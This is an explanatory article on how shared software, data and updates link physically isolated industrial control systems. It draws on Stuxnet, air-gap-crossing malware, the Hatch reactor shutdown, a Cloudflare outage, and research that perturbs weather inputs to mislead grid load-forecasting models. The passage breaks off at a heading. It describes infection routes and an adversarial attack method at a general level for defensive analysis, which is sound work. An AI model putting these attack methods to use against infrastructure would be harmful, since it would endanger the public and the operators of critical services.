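# How Software Links Physically Isolated Control Systems, and What Changes When AI Is Added

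## Control systems, air gaps and the ways separate plants become linked

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as the pumps of a water works, the breakers of a substation or the door locks of an office block. A wrong output from an OT system can flood a street, so many operators keep OT on its own network. Some allow that network no wired or wireless connection to any other, which engineers call an air gap.

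An air gap removes cable and radio links between two plants, but they may still run the same program, schedule operations around the same weather forecast or get repairs from the same supplier. A coupling is a dependence through which a change or failure in one system alters another. A software-layer coupling runs through shared code, data, updates or services, and can exist without any network connection.

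Software coupled separate plants long before the current wave of AI. An AI component here means a learned model and the software that runs it, used in a plant to predict, advise or control. How much changes when plants share one is unsettled. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and infrastructure security, argues that AI adds coupling that the standard accounts do not fully capture. To judge that claim, readers need to know something about what a control system consists of and what keeps it separate from the outside world.

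### One reading, from sensor to office

In a water tower, for example, a sensor near the base measures 6.2 metres of water and sends the reading to a controller, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors or breakers. (Controllers are often called PLCs, for programmable logic controllers, or RTUs, for remote terminal units.) The controller compares the reading with its set point, a target of 7 metres, and starts a pump. When the sensor measures 7 metres, the controller stops the pump. This control loop needs no human and no other computer. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, bases its account of OT on loops like this one, which repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

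A server in a control centre also polls the tower at fixed intervals, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, and displays the depth on an operator's screen, called the human-machine interface. Engineers call this arrangement SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) when the equipment is spread over a wide area. The server copies the reading into a historian, a database of past process values. From there it goes to the business network, where a planner uses a month of readings to buy electricity or schedule pump repairs.

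Engineers number these stops with the Purdue model. The sensor and the pump sit at level 0, the controller at level 1, the SCADA server and the operator's screen at level 2, the historian at level 3, and the office networks at levels 4 and 5. Real plants are messier, but people can use the numbers as a common way to describe where equipment sits.

The levels are especially useful for describing AI, because "AI in infrastructure" can mean very different systems in very different places. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cyber security agencies, describe the uses of AI at each level in joint guidance with seven partner agencies. Some modern controllers at level 1 already run small pre-trained models, for example to detect local anomalies. At levels 2 and 3, predictive models look for early signs of failing equipment. Language models typically belong to levels 4 and 5, where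 they may work on data exported from the plant. A chat assistant is therefore normally several levels away from a pump, while a predictive model can be right next to it.

The traffic up the levels is mostly measurements, while the set points, programs and repairs sent down can change how the pump runs. Field sites often also have a remote-access line that bypasses these levels, so that technicians can diagnose a fault without driving out. NIST notes that many sensors and actuators, which sit at the lowest level, have no means of authentication, so someone could alter, replay or invent their data. A false depth reading of 6.2 metres would reach the planner's spreadsheet in the same way as a true one.

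### What each kind of separation blocks

Designers of traditional OT assumed it would not be connected to outside networks. NIST attributes the move to connect it to business agility and cost, and the planner at level 4 illustrates both. (NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of the guide in January.) Operators who want the readings but worry about the connection can choose from several barriers. People often use the names of these barriers loosely, which causes confusion about what "isolated" means.

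An air gap blocks live traffic in both directions, so nobody can log in from outside and the plant cannot stream readings out. It does not block what people carry into the plant, including laptops, memory sticks, and replacement controllers with software already installed. This is why some specialists call the air gap a myth, a claim best judged by looking at the Stuxnet case.

Segmentation is weaker than an air gap because it divides connected networks with firewalls or similar filters, which pass some traffic and drop the rest. NIST advises operators to permit connections only between adjacent levels, so that a computer at level 4 cannot reach levels 2, 1 or 0 directly. It also recommends a buffer network between office and plant, called the demilitarised zone or DMZ, whose servers handle everything that passes between the two. An intruder who takes over a DMZ server needs only one permitted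 connection to reach the plant. NIST says that rules for outbound traffic vary a lot in practice. A lax outbound rule is riskier than it seems, because an ordinary outbound connection also carries replies back in. In the weakest form of segmentation, the networks share hardware. For example, an eight-port switch can hold one virtual network on ports 1 to 4 and another on ports 5 to 8, separated only by the switch's settings. Some safety functions may call for physical separation instead.

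The third barrier is the one-way gateway, or data diode, which lets data leave a network and physically prevents anything from returning by the same path. An administrator, or an intruder with the administrator's password, can reprogram a firewall, but neither can reverse a data diode because its hardware can only send data one way. A diode between levels 2 and 3 therefore prevents an intrusion in the office or at the historian from reaching the controllers through that connection. It does not block other routes, such as a supplier's modem elsewhere on the site, or control how people use the exported data. If office software misinterprets the exported depth and the planner phones the control room to ask for the tower to be drained, operators could empty it even though the diode is working correctly.

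### Four types of interdependency

Barriers act on connections, but plants can depend on one another without being connected. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) sets out the classification of interdependencies that Thapa and colleagues take as their starting point. Rinaldi and colleagues had recent disruptions in mind, including the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite and California's long power crisis. Penn State World Campus reprints their definitions at length for a course on health-care systems.

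Two infrastructures are physically interdependent if each needs a material output of the other. For example, a railway brings coal to a power station and needs the electricity that the station generates. An infrastructure has a cyber interdependency if its condition depends on "information transmitted through the information infrastructure", meaning computers and communication networks. For example, a power grid relies on its SCADA system.

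Geographic interdependency, by contrast, causes correlated failures in systems that do not influence one another. For example, a bridge may carry road traffic, with a power line and an optical cable beneath it. None of the three affects the others, but if the bridge is damaged, all three fail together.

Two infrastructures are logically interdependent when the state of each depends on the state of the other through a mechanism that is not physical, cyber or geographic. For example, cheap petrol causes congestion because more people decide to drive on holiday. The category is hard to work with because it consists of whatever the others leave out. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) observed that most analyses concentrated on the physical and cyber types, with some attention to the geographic.

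### Whether "cyber" already covers the AI case

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, accept that in the classical analysis failure spreads mainly through physical, cyber, geographic and logical links. But they claim that integrating AI introduces "additional software-layer coupling not fully captured in traditional risk models", which they describe as bypassing physical isolation. They sketch a chain in which a poisoned forecast leads to a bad decision about which generators to run. That decision sets off protective relays, which black out several systems. They also worry about speed, about AI protection systems that amplify a disturbance instead of damping it, and about many operators sharing one model, so that a single compromise upstream reaches all of them at once.

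The term "software-layer coupling" does not appear among the survey's nine core definitions, so the claim has to be tested on examples.

In the poisoned forecast case, a company sends ten utilities an incorrect forecast of the next day's electricity demand over the internet. The state of each utility then depends on information transmitted through the information infrastructure, which is almost exactly how the 2001 scheme defines cyber interdependency. The classification is the same whether a neural network or a clerk produced the forecast.

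Shared models are harder to classify. Two air-gapped plants in different countries might each install the same supplier's fault-detection model by hand, from a disc, and that model might be unable to detect one kind of bearing failure. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly describe cyber interdependencies as connecting infrastructures through electronic, informational links, and no such link exists between these plants while they run. Counting the disc as a link would stretch the category to cover everything anyone has ever copied, including engineering textbooks. The geographic type does describe one cause producing several failures without the affected plants influencing each other, but it requires the plants to be close together. Even the logical type fits badly, because it requires each plant's state to depend on the other's, and here it does not.

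The 2001 scheme therefore has a gap, which has very little to do with AI. Every step of the argument would still hold if the model were replaced with a faulty unit conversion in the controllers' built-in software. Reliability engineers have for decades called this common-cause failure, the failure of several systems from one shared cause. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen trace the first guideline on modelling it to the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

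Thapa and colleagues concede much of this. They call the spread of failure between infrastructures an inherited problem that AI intensifies and reconfigures, and they say that shared-model dependency is "not a wholly new class of dependency risk". They see the difference as one of degree. A few large models underlie a great many products, and operators often cannot list what an AI product depends on because inventories of AI parts are still immature. Automated decisions may also happen faster than people can supervise them.

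The survey's claims about concentration and opacity seem plausible, but its claim about speed is weaker. It contrasts AI-mediated failures with physical failures that spread over hours and leave operators time to respond, yet a power grid can collapse within minutes as its protective relays trip, with no AI involved. The survey is also about frontier AI (large general-purpose models), but its leading example is a demand forecaster, which is usually a narrow predictive model. CISA and ASD's ACSC place such models in the operational levels, and utilities have used them for years.

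The survey coded 226 sources, each of which could count under several headings. Only 23 dealt with the spread of failure between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence and 65 on ways of compromising data, models and suppliers. These are counts of publications, so they do not measure how often failures spread. The survey calls the evidence sparse, says that AI "plausibly" introduces new coupling, and notes that failures of this kind are difficult to observe. Few recorded cases could therefore mean either that the failures are rare or that nobody was in a position to see them.

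### Three routes: dependencies, data and updates

Describing how the coupling forms would be more useful for studying actual incidents than adding another category of interdependency. Coupling forms in three main ways.

A software dependency is code or a data file that a plant relies on and someone else produced. Examples are an operating system, a library for reading a network protocol, and a file of model weights, the learned numbers that determine what an AI model does. Two plants with the same dependency share its flaws from the day they install it, even if the flaws never become apparent.

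Shared data is information that several systems act on, or that one system produces and another uses. Examples include weather forecasts, electricity prices, and the tower's depth once it reaches the planner. The coupling lasts as long as the data flows, and a bad value causes damage when a person or system acts on it.

An update channel is the route by which a supplier delivers new code, settings or models to installed systems. Its purpose is to change those systems, which normally trust it, and it can change many sites on the same day.

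An AI component can use all three routes at once. Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain to include data sources, model weights, software libraries, cloud providers, update channels and the document collections that a language model retrieves from. The barriers described earlier affect the three routes very differently.

| Route | Air gap | Segmentation | One-way gateway, data outward only |
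|---|---|---|---|
| Software dependency, already installed | No effect | No effect on the flaw; may block an attacker's access to it | No effect on the flaw; blocks access through the gateway |
| Shared data | No live exchange; people can carry files | Passes where the rules allow | Leaves the plant; cannot return by the same path |
| Update channel | Works only by hand | Passes where the rules allow | Works only by hand or through another connection |

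### The arithmetic of a shared cause

A common-cause failure needs a cause and something that exposes several components to it at once. Engineers call the second a coupling factor, and standard examples include a shared design, shared hardware and shared maintenance. The simplest way to quantify common-cause failures is the beta-factor model, in which β (beta) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause.

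Suppose each of two plants has a 0.01 probability of failing in a given week. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same week is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one week in ten thousand.

Now let a tenth of each plant's failures come from a cause that they share, so that β = 0.1. The probability of 0.01 splits into a shared part of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and a separate part of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Both plants fail if the shared cause strikes, or if their separate causes happen to strike in the same week:

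0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

That is about eleven times the figure for independent plants, although each plant is no less reliable than before, so inspecting only one of them would not reveal the difference.

If each plant fails with probability p, and β is the share of failures that have a common cause, the chance that two plants fail together is roughly βp + ((1 − β)p)². When p is small and β is noticeably larger than p, the first term dominates, and the joint risk is about β/p times what it would be if failures were independent. The relative increase is therefore larger for more reliable plants. With p at 0.001 and β at 0.1, joint failure is about 100 times likelier than it would be with independent failures. Adding plants does not help much. For three independent plants with p = 0.01, the chance that all fail together is one in a million. With β at 0.1, it stays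 at about one in a thousand, however many plants are added. This is the effect Rausand and Lundteigen mean when they warn that common-cause failures can undo the effects of redundancy.

The model is crude and tends to be pessimistic. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software vendor's manual, explains that it assumes every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. Software flaws often behave differently, because a flaw has no effect until something triggers it, so whether a shared flaw causes a joint failure depends heavily on timing. The two plants with the blind fault detector would each need a bearing to fail in that particular way, and since the plants are in different countries, this could happen years apart. A flaw triggered by a certain date would affect both plants together, because their clocks reach that date together. Update channels can also line up the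 timing, and a faulty update sent to every site in one morning comes close to the model's assumption.

The tenth in the example is only illustrative. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, engineers estimate β from a checklist about design and operating practice. This requires judgement even for two valves in one pipe, and more for two plants that share a model.

### What to ask of each case

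Plants can be "linked" by a memory stick, a weather feed or an identical bug, so the word is vague without further details. Five questions cover most of those details.

- What crossed? It may have been a reading, a file, a command or a new version of a program. If nothing crossed at the time of the failure, what did the sites already have in common?
- In which direction did it go? Data that leaves a plant can mislead people outside, while data that enters can change what the plant does.
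- Who controlled it: the operator, a supplier, or an intruder posing as one of them?
- What checked it before it took effect, and was the check capable of catching this particular fault?
- What happened when it failed? The plant may have stopped, carried on wrongly, or switched to a local fallback, a simpler control method on site that takes over when a remote service or AI component fails.

The answers for the water tower are reassuring. The tower sent a depth reading outward, under the utility's own control, and perhaps the only check on it was a rule that a depth cannot be negative. If the line to the control centre fails, the controller keeps filling the tower to 7 metres as before. That depends on how the system is designed, however. NIST points out that a loss of network communication can itself trip a plant's fail-safe, and advises operators to decide in advance how much loss their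 equipment should tolerate before that happens.

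## Stuxnet: engineering files carried into an isolated plant

Stuxnet is malware that reprograms industrial controllers. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported it in June 2010. Its most likely target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The control systems there had no internet connection, but people still had to bring engineering files into the plant, and the malware seems to have travelled with them.

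Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, whose metal rotors spin at about 63,000 revolutions per minute. At the time, Iran operated them in groups of 164, called cascades, and Siemens controllers set the rotor speeds and worked the valves. An engineer programs these controllers from a Windows computer, often a laptop, that runs Siemens's Step 7 software. Step 7 stores the program and its settings in a set of files called a project. According to the *Stuxnet Dossier*, the security company Symantec's analysis of the malware, these computers often have no connection to the internet or even to the site's internal network. The engineer connects the computer to the controller, loads the program and unplugs, and the controller then runs by itself.

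### From contractor to centrifuge

The fullest account of the attack is *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) by Ralph Langner, a specialist in control-system security. He argues that the attackers avoided the plant's own defences by infecting the computers of contractors, who had weaker security and were allowed to work in the plant. Sooner or later the contractors would carry the malware in on laptops and memory sticks.

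In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues date the earliest known version to November 2007 at the latest. They found that it spread only by infecting the engineers' own Step 7 project files. When somebody put a memory stick into an infected computer, the malware added itself to any project archive on the stick. Opening that project in Step 7 on another computer infected that computer too. The infected project had no effect on a computer without Step 7.

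The 2009 and 2010 versions also exploited flaws in Windows, so a USB stick could infect a computer that had never run Step 7. Langner suggests that the attackers had lost direct access to people who could enter the plant, which is a reasonable guess.

On a computer that ran Step 7, Stuxnet replaced the software library that handles communication with controllers. This let it insert its own code into a controller and hide that code from an engineer who read the program back to check it.

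Stuxnet contained two attacks on the centrifuges. The older one closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Before it began, the malicious code recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop to the control room and to the controller's legitimate program. The later attack drove the rotors up to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month afterwards, it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up to speed.

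Langner found that the replay did not hide the speed changes, although many accounts say it did. The speed attack suspended the controller's normal program, which refreshed the speed reading, so any screen that displayed the reading would have stayed at the last normal value. It is as if the water tower's display stayed at 6.2 metres while the tower overflowed. Langner adds that anyone in the hall could have heard the difference if they had taken off their ear protectors.

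### What investigators documented and what they inferred

The code is the best-documented part of the Stuxnet case because anyone with a sample can analyze it. The *Primary Stuxnet Advisory* from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for control systems, lists USB devices and Step 7 projects among the known routes of infection.

The early infections are also well documented, because each copy of the 2009 and 2010 versions kept a log of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used the logs in 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) named them. Four worked in industrial automation, among them Foolad Technic, which builds control systems for steel and power plants. The fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, a developer of the centrifuges, but Kaspersky could not rule out another company with a similar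 name.

The logs also cast doubt on the popular account that Stuxnet travelled by memory stick at every step. One copy infected its first computer about 12 hours after the attackers compiled it, which Kaspersky argues is almost certainly too fast for a stick to have travelled from the attackers to the victim.

Accounts of how the malware got from these companies into Natanz rely on inference. Symantec calls its own account of the attack speculation, and Langner notes that no information exists on how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet infected. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, confirmed in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", but the head of the country's atomic energy agency said that staff had caught the virus before it did any harm.

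The damage is even harder to establish. The usual figure of 1,000 centrifuges comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). The analysts used international inspectors' counts. In November 2009 the plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed. By the following February, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one part of the plant, and the analysts concluded that it had replaced about 1,000 machines around that time.

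They had good reason to suspect Stuxnet. Its code listed a normal motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, almost exactly that of Iran's centrifuges. But they could not confirm that the plant used the kinds of motor power supply the malware looked for, or rule out a batch of badly made machines as the cause. These centrifuges often broke anyway. At a failure rate of ten per cent a year, which officials close to the inspectors thought possible, a plant of that size would lose nearly 870 in an ordinary year, though it was odd to lose so many within a few months.

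The estimate was stated with more certainty as it was repeated. The December 2010 report had a question mark in its title. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), a news report from February, still presented the destruction as a belief. By October, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), where the three analysts worked, was stating it as fact. Two years later, Langner still called the outcome at Natanz unclear, although the same paper estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years. Stuxnet very probably attacked this plant, but nobody has established how much damage it did.

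### The project file as the coupling

Banning memory sticks would not have ended Natanz's dependence on its contractors, because a laptop or a disc can carry the same project files. The plant could not do without those files, because somebody has to write the program that determines when a controller closes a valve, and revise it when the equipment changes. The equipment did change at Natanz, where Langner records that Iran altered the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades.

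The design of the 2007 version is good evidence for this dependence. Its developers gave it no other way to reach a new site, so they were relying on someone to bring in a Step 7 project and open it. The project was therefore both a software dependency and, whenever someone revised it, an update delivered by hand.

These files went through very few checks on the way in. Langner writes that contractors could connect their equipment to the most critical systems without any challenge from guards. A virus scan would not have helped. Somebody uploaded the early version of Stuxnet to a public scanning service in 2007, and the antivirus industry took about six years to recognise it. It looked like an ordinary Step 7 project, or at worst a pirated one, since the copyright notice was missing. An effective check would have had to compare the code in the controller with the code the engineer meant to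 put there, using a computer the malware had not reached.

Stuxnet also got out through contractors. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran. Langner attributes the spread to firms that worked at Natanz and took their laptops to other clients. Kaspersky's logs include one such jump, in April 2010, from the automation company Behpajooh to what was most likely Iran's largest steelmaker. By July that branch of the infection had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

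Two isolated plants that share only a contractor could therefore get the same infection. The attack code ran only where it found equipment matching its target, so the plants would not suffer the same damage. The attackers chose that limit, and a less careful attacker could have left it out. Other files can enter isolated plants the same way, including suppliers' installers, which attackers have also infected, and AI models that staff install from a disc.

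### Seventeen toolkits and one route

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) reviewed every publicly known malware toolkit built to work across air gaps and counted 17, some of them 15 years apart. All used USB drives to carry data across the gap and attacked Windows computers. ESET attributes them all to advanced persistent threat groups, the industry's term for skilled and usually state-backed intruders.

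With most of the toolkits, the attackers first infect an internet-connected computer, often by email. The malware waits for someone to plug in a USB drive and copies itself onto it. When the drive reaches the isolated network, the malware collects files, and it sends them to the attackers once the drive is back in a connected computer. About half of the toolkits can only carry data out, so the attackers can't send in new commands. ESET found espionage functions in all the toolkits and sabotage functions in at least one.

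*Jumping Air Gaps* (Schneier, 2018) describes how researchers at Ben-Gurion University have made isolated computers leak data through fan noise, heat and blinking drive lights. But ESET knew of no publicly disclosed attack that used such a channel.

The count of 17 is a minimum, because security companies discover much malware through reports their products send back, and computers behind an air gap send none. More cases have since come to light. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes custom tools that a spying group used against an embassy's isolated computers. Sabotage may also be more common than it seems. In *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program*, Fountain (2026) reported on a newly uncovered tool that corrupted calculations.

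### Byres's case against air gaps

In a column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the controls engineer Eric Byres concluded from Stuxnet that the air gap is a fairy tale. He said consultants who recommend one do their clients a serious disservice.

In Byres's example, a plant disconnects its control network from the office network. A consultant then sends new controller logic to fix a design flaw that has been causing stoppages. Adobe issues a critical patch for the program staff use to read their manuals, and the laboratory sends a better process recipe. No company can ignore all of these, so an engineer brings the files in on a memory stick, a laptop or a CD, or sets up a modem. Malware can use any of these routes. Disconnecting the network has therefore replaced one path with several that Byres considers "more difficult to manage and just as easy to infect".

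Byres also doubts that many air gaps exist, except perhaps in very high-risk systems such as nuclear reactor controls. The column quotes Sean McGurk, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, on hundreds of assessments of private companies. None of the assessments found a control network separate from the business network. The average site had 11 direct connections between the two, and the worst had 250. A blog post from ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, adds that staff who cannot get remote access often set up their own mobile hotspots, though it gives no figures.

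McGurk's numbers are a good reason to distrust an operator who claims to have an air gap, but they don't show how well a real one works, since none of those plants had one. Byres is right that files must come in even when the gap is real, and Natanz is a very good example.

The claim that the new paths are "just as easy to infect" is much weaker. ESET wrote in 2024 that breaching an isolated network takes far more resources than breaching one on the internet, and in an earlier review it found only advanced groups building the tools to do it. That review counted only malware with a hidden way of communicating across the gap, so it left out ordinary viruses that arrive by chance on a USB stick. Those may be common in isolated plants, but an intruder who wants to work inside such a plant deliberately needs much more than an ordinary virus.

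### What isolation cost the attackers

Symantec guessed that the later version of Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. It exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, and the attackers signed it with certificates belonging to two hardware companies. Langner argues that they must also have tested it on a working copy of a cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride. The attackers registered their first control server in November 2005, more than four years before anyone exposed the operation.

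The air gap accounts for only part of this expense. Langner attributes well over half of the development cost to hiding the attack, and the attackers would have needed a test cascade even with a network connection into the plant. Because the plant was isolated, they could not count on steering the malware once it was inside, so they had to write every step of the sabotage in advance. A change in the layout of the cascades would have made the valve attack useless. The attackers also had no technical way to call off the attack in controllers that Stuxnet had already infected. If Langner is right about why the later versions spread so aggressively, the air gap also helped to expose the operation, because the spreading made the malware much easier to notice.

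Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* calls network separation good but insufficient, and harshly criticizes anyone who recommends air gaps as the remedy for an attack that crossed one. It also predicts cheaper imitations. Power stations and waterworks use products from a handful of suppliers, often in near-identical configurations, so an attacker who did not care about secrecy could reuse one method at many sites.

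That warning about shared products is serious, but attackers who want to spend little effort will start with systems that are easy to reach. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyses a campaign against control systems exposed to the internet. Unit 42 classifies the campaign as a nation-state attack, so state-backed groups also use easy routes when they find them. That method cannot reach a controller that has no connection.

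Stuxnet proved that a determined attacker can cross an air gap, but the gap is still useful. It keeps out everyone who depends on a live connection and limits the occasions on which something can get in. Nguyen (2026) writes in *Air-Gapped* that modern security designs treat isolation as "a control objective rather than a fixed condition", which fits a plant that is isolated only between deliveries.

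In the announcement of its review, ESET (2021) advised operators to remove or disable USB ports where they can, clean every drive before bringing it in, and stop programs from running directly off it. These measures would block most of the techniques in the 17 toolkits. They would be less effective against an infected Step 7 project, because an engineer has to open the project to do the job.

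## Bad data crossing a boundary: the Hatch nuclear plant, Cloudflare and grid load forecasts

Stuxnet's developers had to get their own code running inside Natanz, but bad data can cause a failure on the far side of a boundary without hostile code, because legitimate programs act on it. For example, a reading may be missing, a file may have too many rows, or a temperature may be three degrees too high.

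### A reactor stops after an office update

On the afternoon of 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant near Baxley, Georgia, shut down automatically from full power. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) traced the shutdown to a software update on one computer in the plant's business network. That computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems, and the update synchronised the data on both machines. When the business computer restarted, it also reset the data on the control system.

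According to Krebs, the safety systems then interpreted the lack of data as a drop in the water that cools the nuclear fuel, and shut the reactor down. It stayed off for 48 hours.

In its first notice to the regulator, included in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), the plant reported that the water really did fall, because the reactor lost its normal supply of feedwater. The reactor shut down automatically when the level in its vessel was 3 inches above the gauge's zero mark. The level kept falling to about 60 inches below zero before two emergency systems, which had started at 35 inches below, brought it back up. The top of the fuel is about 150 inches below zero, so about 90 inches of water still covered it at the lowest point. Operators had to take manual control of one emergency system when its flow began to oscillate.

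The plant was still investigating the cause when it filed that notice. The two accounts are consistent if the reset disturbed equipment that supplies water to the reactor, so that missing data led to a real loss of water. This is an inference, because neither account describes that step. In both accounts the safety systems worked, and a spokeswoman for Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, told Krebs that they had performed as designed.

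The spokeswoman also said that technicians already knew of two-way communication between certain computers on the business and control networks. They had found it while looking for security weaknesses but had not yet fixed it. The engineer who installed the update did not know that the software would synchronise the two systems, or that a restart on one side would force a reset on the other. Monitoring only required data to travel outward, so a one-way gateway would have let the office computer keep monitoring and blocked the reset. After the shutdown, engineers physically removed all network connections between the affected servers.

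Cutting the link closed this route, but a program can also mistake missing data for a real reading within a single network. If it receives no reading, it may store a zero, which looks like a measurement. If a water tower's controller did this with the depth, it would run the pump until the tower overflowed. A reactor can respond safely to doubtful data by shutting down, although here that meant losing two days of electricity generation. Many other plants have no single action that is safe whichever way the data are wrong.

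### Cloudflare: one file on every machine

On 18 November 2025, a single data file caused failures across the worldwide network of Cloudflare, a company that relays web traffic between sites and their visitors. The machines involved handled web requests and controlled no physical equipment, so this was not an OT failure. The case is still useful here because the file belonged to an AI component and Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed post-mortem the same day.

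Cloudflare's bot-detection model scores each web request by how likely it is to come from an automated program. The model relies on a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to make the prediction. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network, because operators of malicious bots change tactics quickly.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query requested the columns of a particular table without specifying which database to use. That had worked while only one database was visible. The change made a second, underlying database visible too, so the query returned many of the features twice.

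The software on Cloudflare's machines reserves memory for at most 200 features, and the model normally uses about 60. The faulty file had more than 200. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which doesn't quite fit those numbers.) On machines with the newer version of the traffic software, the program couldn't handle the error and crashed, so visitors got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots turned away many genuine visitors.

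The crash was obvious, but zero is a valid score, so a customer would have had to notice the missing visitors to know that anything was wrong.

Adding more machines would not have helped, since they all ran software with the same limit and received the same file within minutes. In the beta-factor model, β was close to 1. Cloudflare had been careful to make the change that triggered the outage gradually, updating one part of the database cluster at a time. But the query ran on one part of the cluster every five minutes, and the whole network received a bad file if that part had been updated and a good one otherwise.

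The network therefore kept failing and recovering, which led the engineers to suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time, making an attack seem more likely. The first customer errors appeared at 11:28. At 14:24 the engineers stopped producing new files, and by 14:30 they had distributed an old one and restored most traffic. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring firm, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected.

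AI contributed to the outage because Cloudflare's bot-detection model needed a file that changed every few minutes and reached every machine at once. The model's predictions did not cause the outage, and an overlong list of blocked addresses could have crashed the same kind of software. An operator who runs one fault-detection model at fifty pumping stations and refreshes its settings from a central server has built the same arrangement.

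The limit of 200 was in effect a check on incoming data, but the program applied it at the last moment and crashed when the file exceeded it. Applying the same limit before the file left the central system would have prevented the outage. Cloudflare plans to check the files it generates as strictly as user input, and to add more switches for turning off a feature across the whole network.

### Wrong temperatures and a shortage of generators

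A count or a size limit can catch a malformed file, but not a file of the right length that contains believable but wrong numbers. Electricity grids depend every day on files that could contain such errors. Large generators need notice to start, so operators decide a day ahead which ones to run. They base the decision on a load forecast, a prediction of how much electricity customers will use, and the forecast depends heavily on temperatures that often come from an outside weather service.

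Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, tested what would happen if somebody altered those temperatures before they reached the forecasting model. They used hourly Swiss electricity demand from January 2015 to May 2017 and day-ahead weather forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel from the online service Dark Sky. They trained three kinds of neural network on 80 per cent of the data and used the rest for validation and testing.

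The attacker could change only the temperatures, and each by no more than a fixed amount. The attacker knew what kind of neural network the operator used but not its learned parameters, and knew nothing about the generators. With these limits, the attacker had two ways to find harmful changes.

One was to query the forecasting model, which may be possible where a company sells forecasts as an online service. The attacker raises one temperature by a tiny amount δ, then lowers it by δ, and compares the two forecasts:

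slope ≈ (forecast with +δ − forecast with −δ) / 2δ

If the slope is negative, a warmer value lowers the forecast, so an attacker who wants a low forecast raises that temperature slightly. The attacker adjusts each of the other temperatures according to its own slope, then repeats the process until the changes reach the permitted limit. The other method was to train a copy of the model on historical data, work out the changes on the copy, and use them against the original. The researchers trained the copy on the same data as the original, which favours the attacker, and they acknowledge that different data could weaken the attack.

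The table gives the average percentage error of the forecasts when the attacker could change each temperature by up to 4°F (2.2°C).

| Forecasting model | Correct temperatures | Attacker trains a copy | Attacker queries the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| Long short-term memory network | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

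Errors rose six- to eightfold. Even with a limit of 1°F, the forecast moved by more than 500 megawatts (MW) in some hours, on a system where demand was normally 6,500 to 9,500 MW.

Chen and colleagues simulated the effect on a grid with seven generators and a total capacity of 11,900 MW. The simulated operator used the false forecast to choose which generators to switch on, then had to meet the real demand with those generators alone. When the attacker raised the forecast, the operator ran more generators than necessary. On some days this added four or five times the normal hourly running cost of about $72,000.

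Pushing the forecast down was worse. Over ten weeks, the operator had to cut off some customers on 27 to 31 per cent of days, depending on the method of attack. On 86 to 90 per cent of days, the running generators could not increase their output as fast as demand rose. In one example, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500 MW generator off. The operator held a reserve of 3 per cent of forecast demand, at most about 285 MW in normal conditions, but the forecasts could be wrong by over 1,000 MW.

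A follow-up paper, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), added power lines with limited capacity. On a standard test grid with 14 connection points, an attacker who knew the layout and could change temperature data by 5°F caused power cuts on more than 100 of 122 test days. On more than 40 of those days, altering the forecast at a single point was enough.

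The forecast errors are convincing, at least for these models, but the power cuts depend much more on how the researchers set up the simulation. Their simulated operator never gets a newer forecast during the day, starts an extra generator or imports electricity, all of which real operators can do. The researchers also assumed access to the weather data instead of breaking into a weather service to get it. They wrote that the altered temperature curves looked enough like the originals to escape an operator's inspection, but did not show them to any operators.

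### What later studies found

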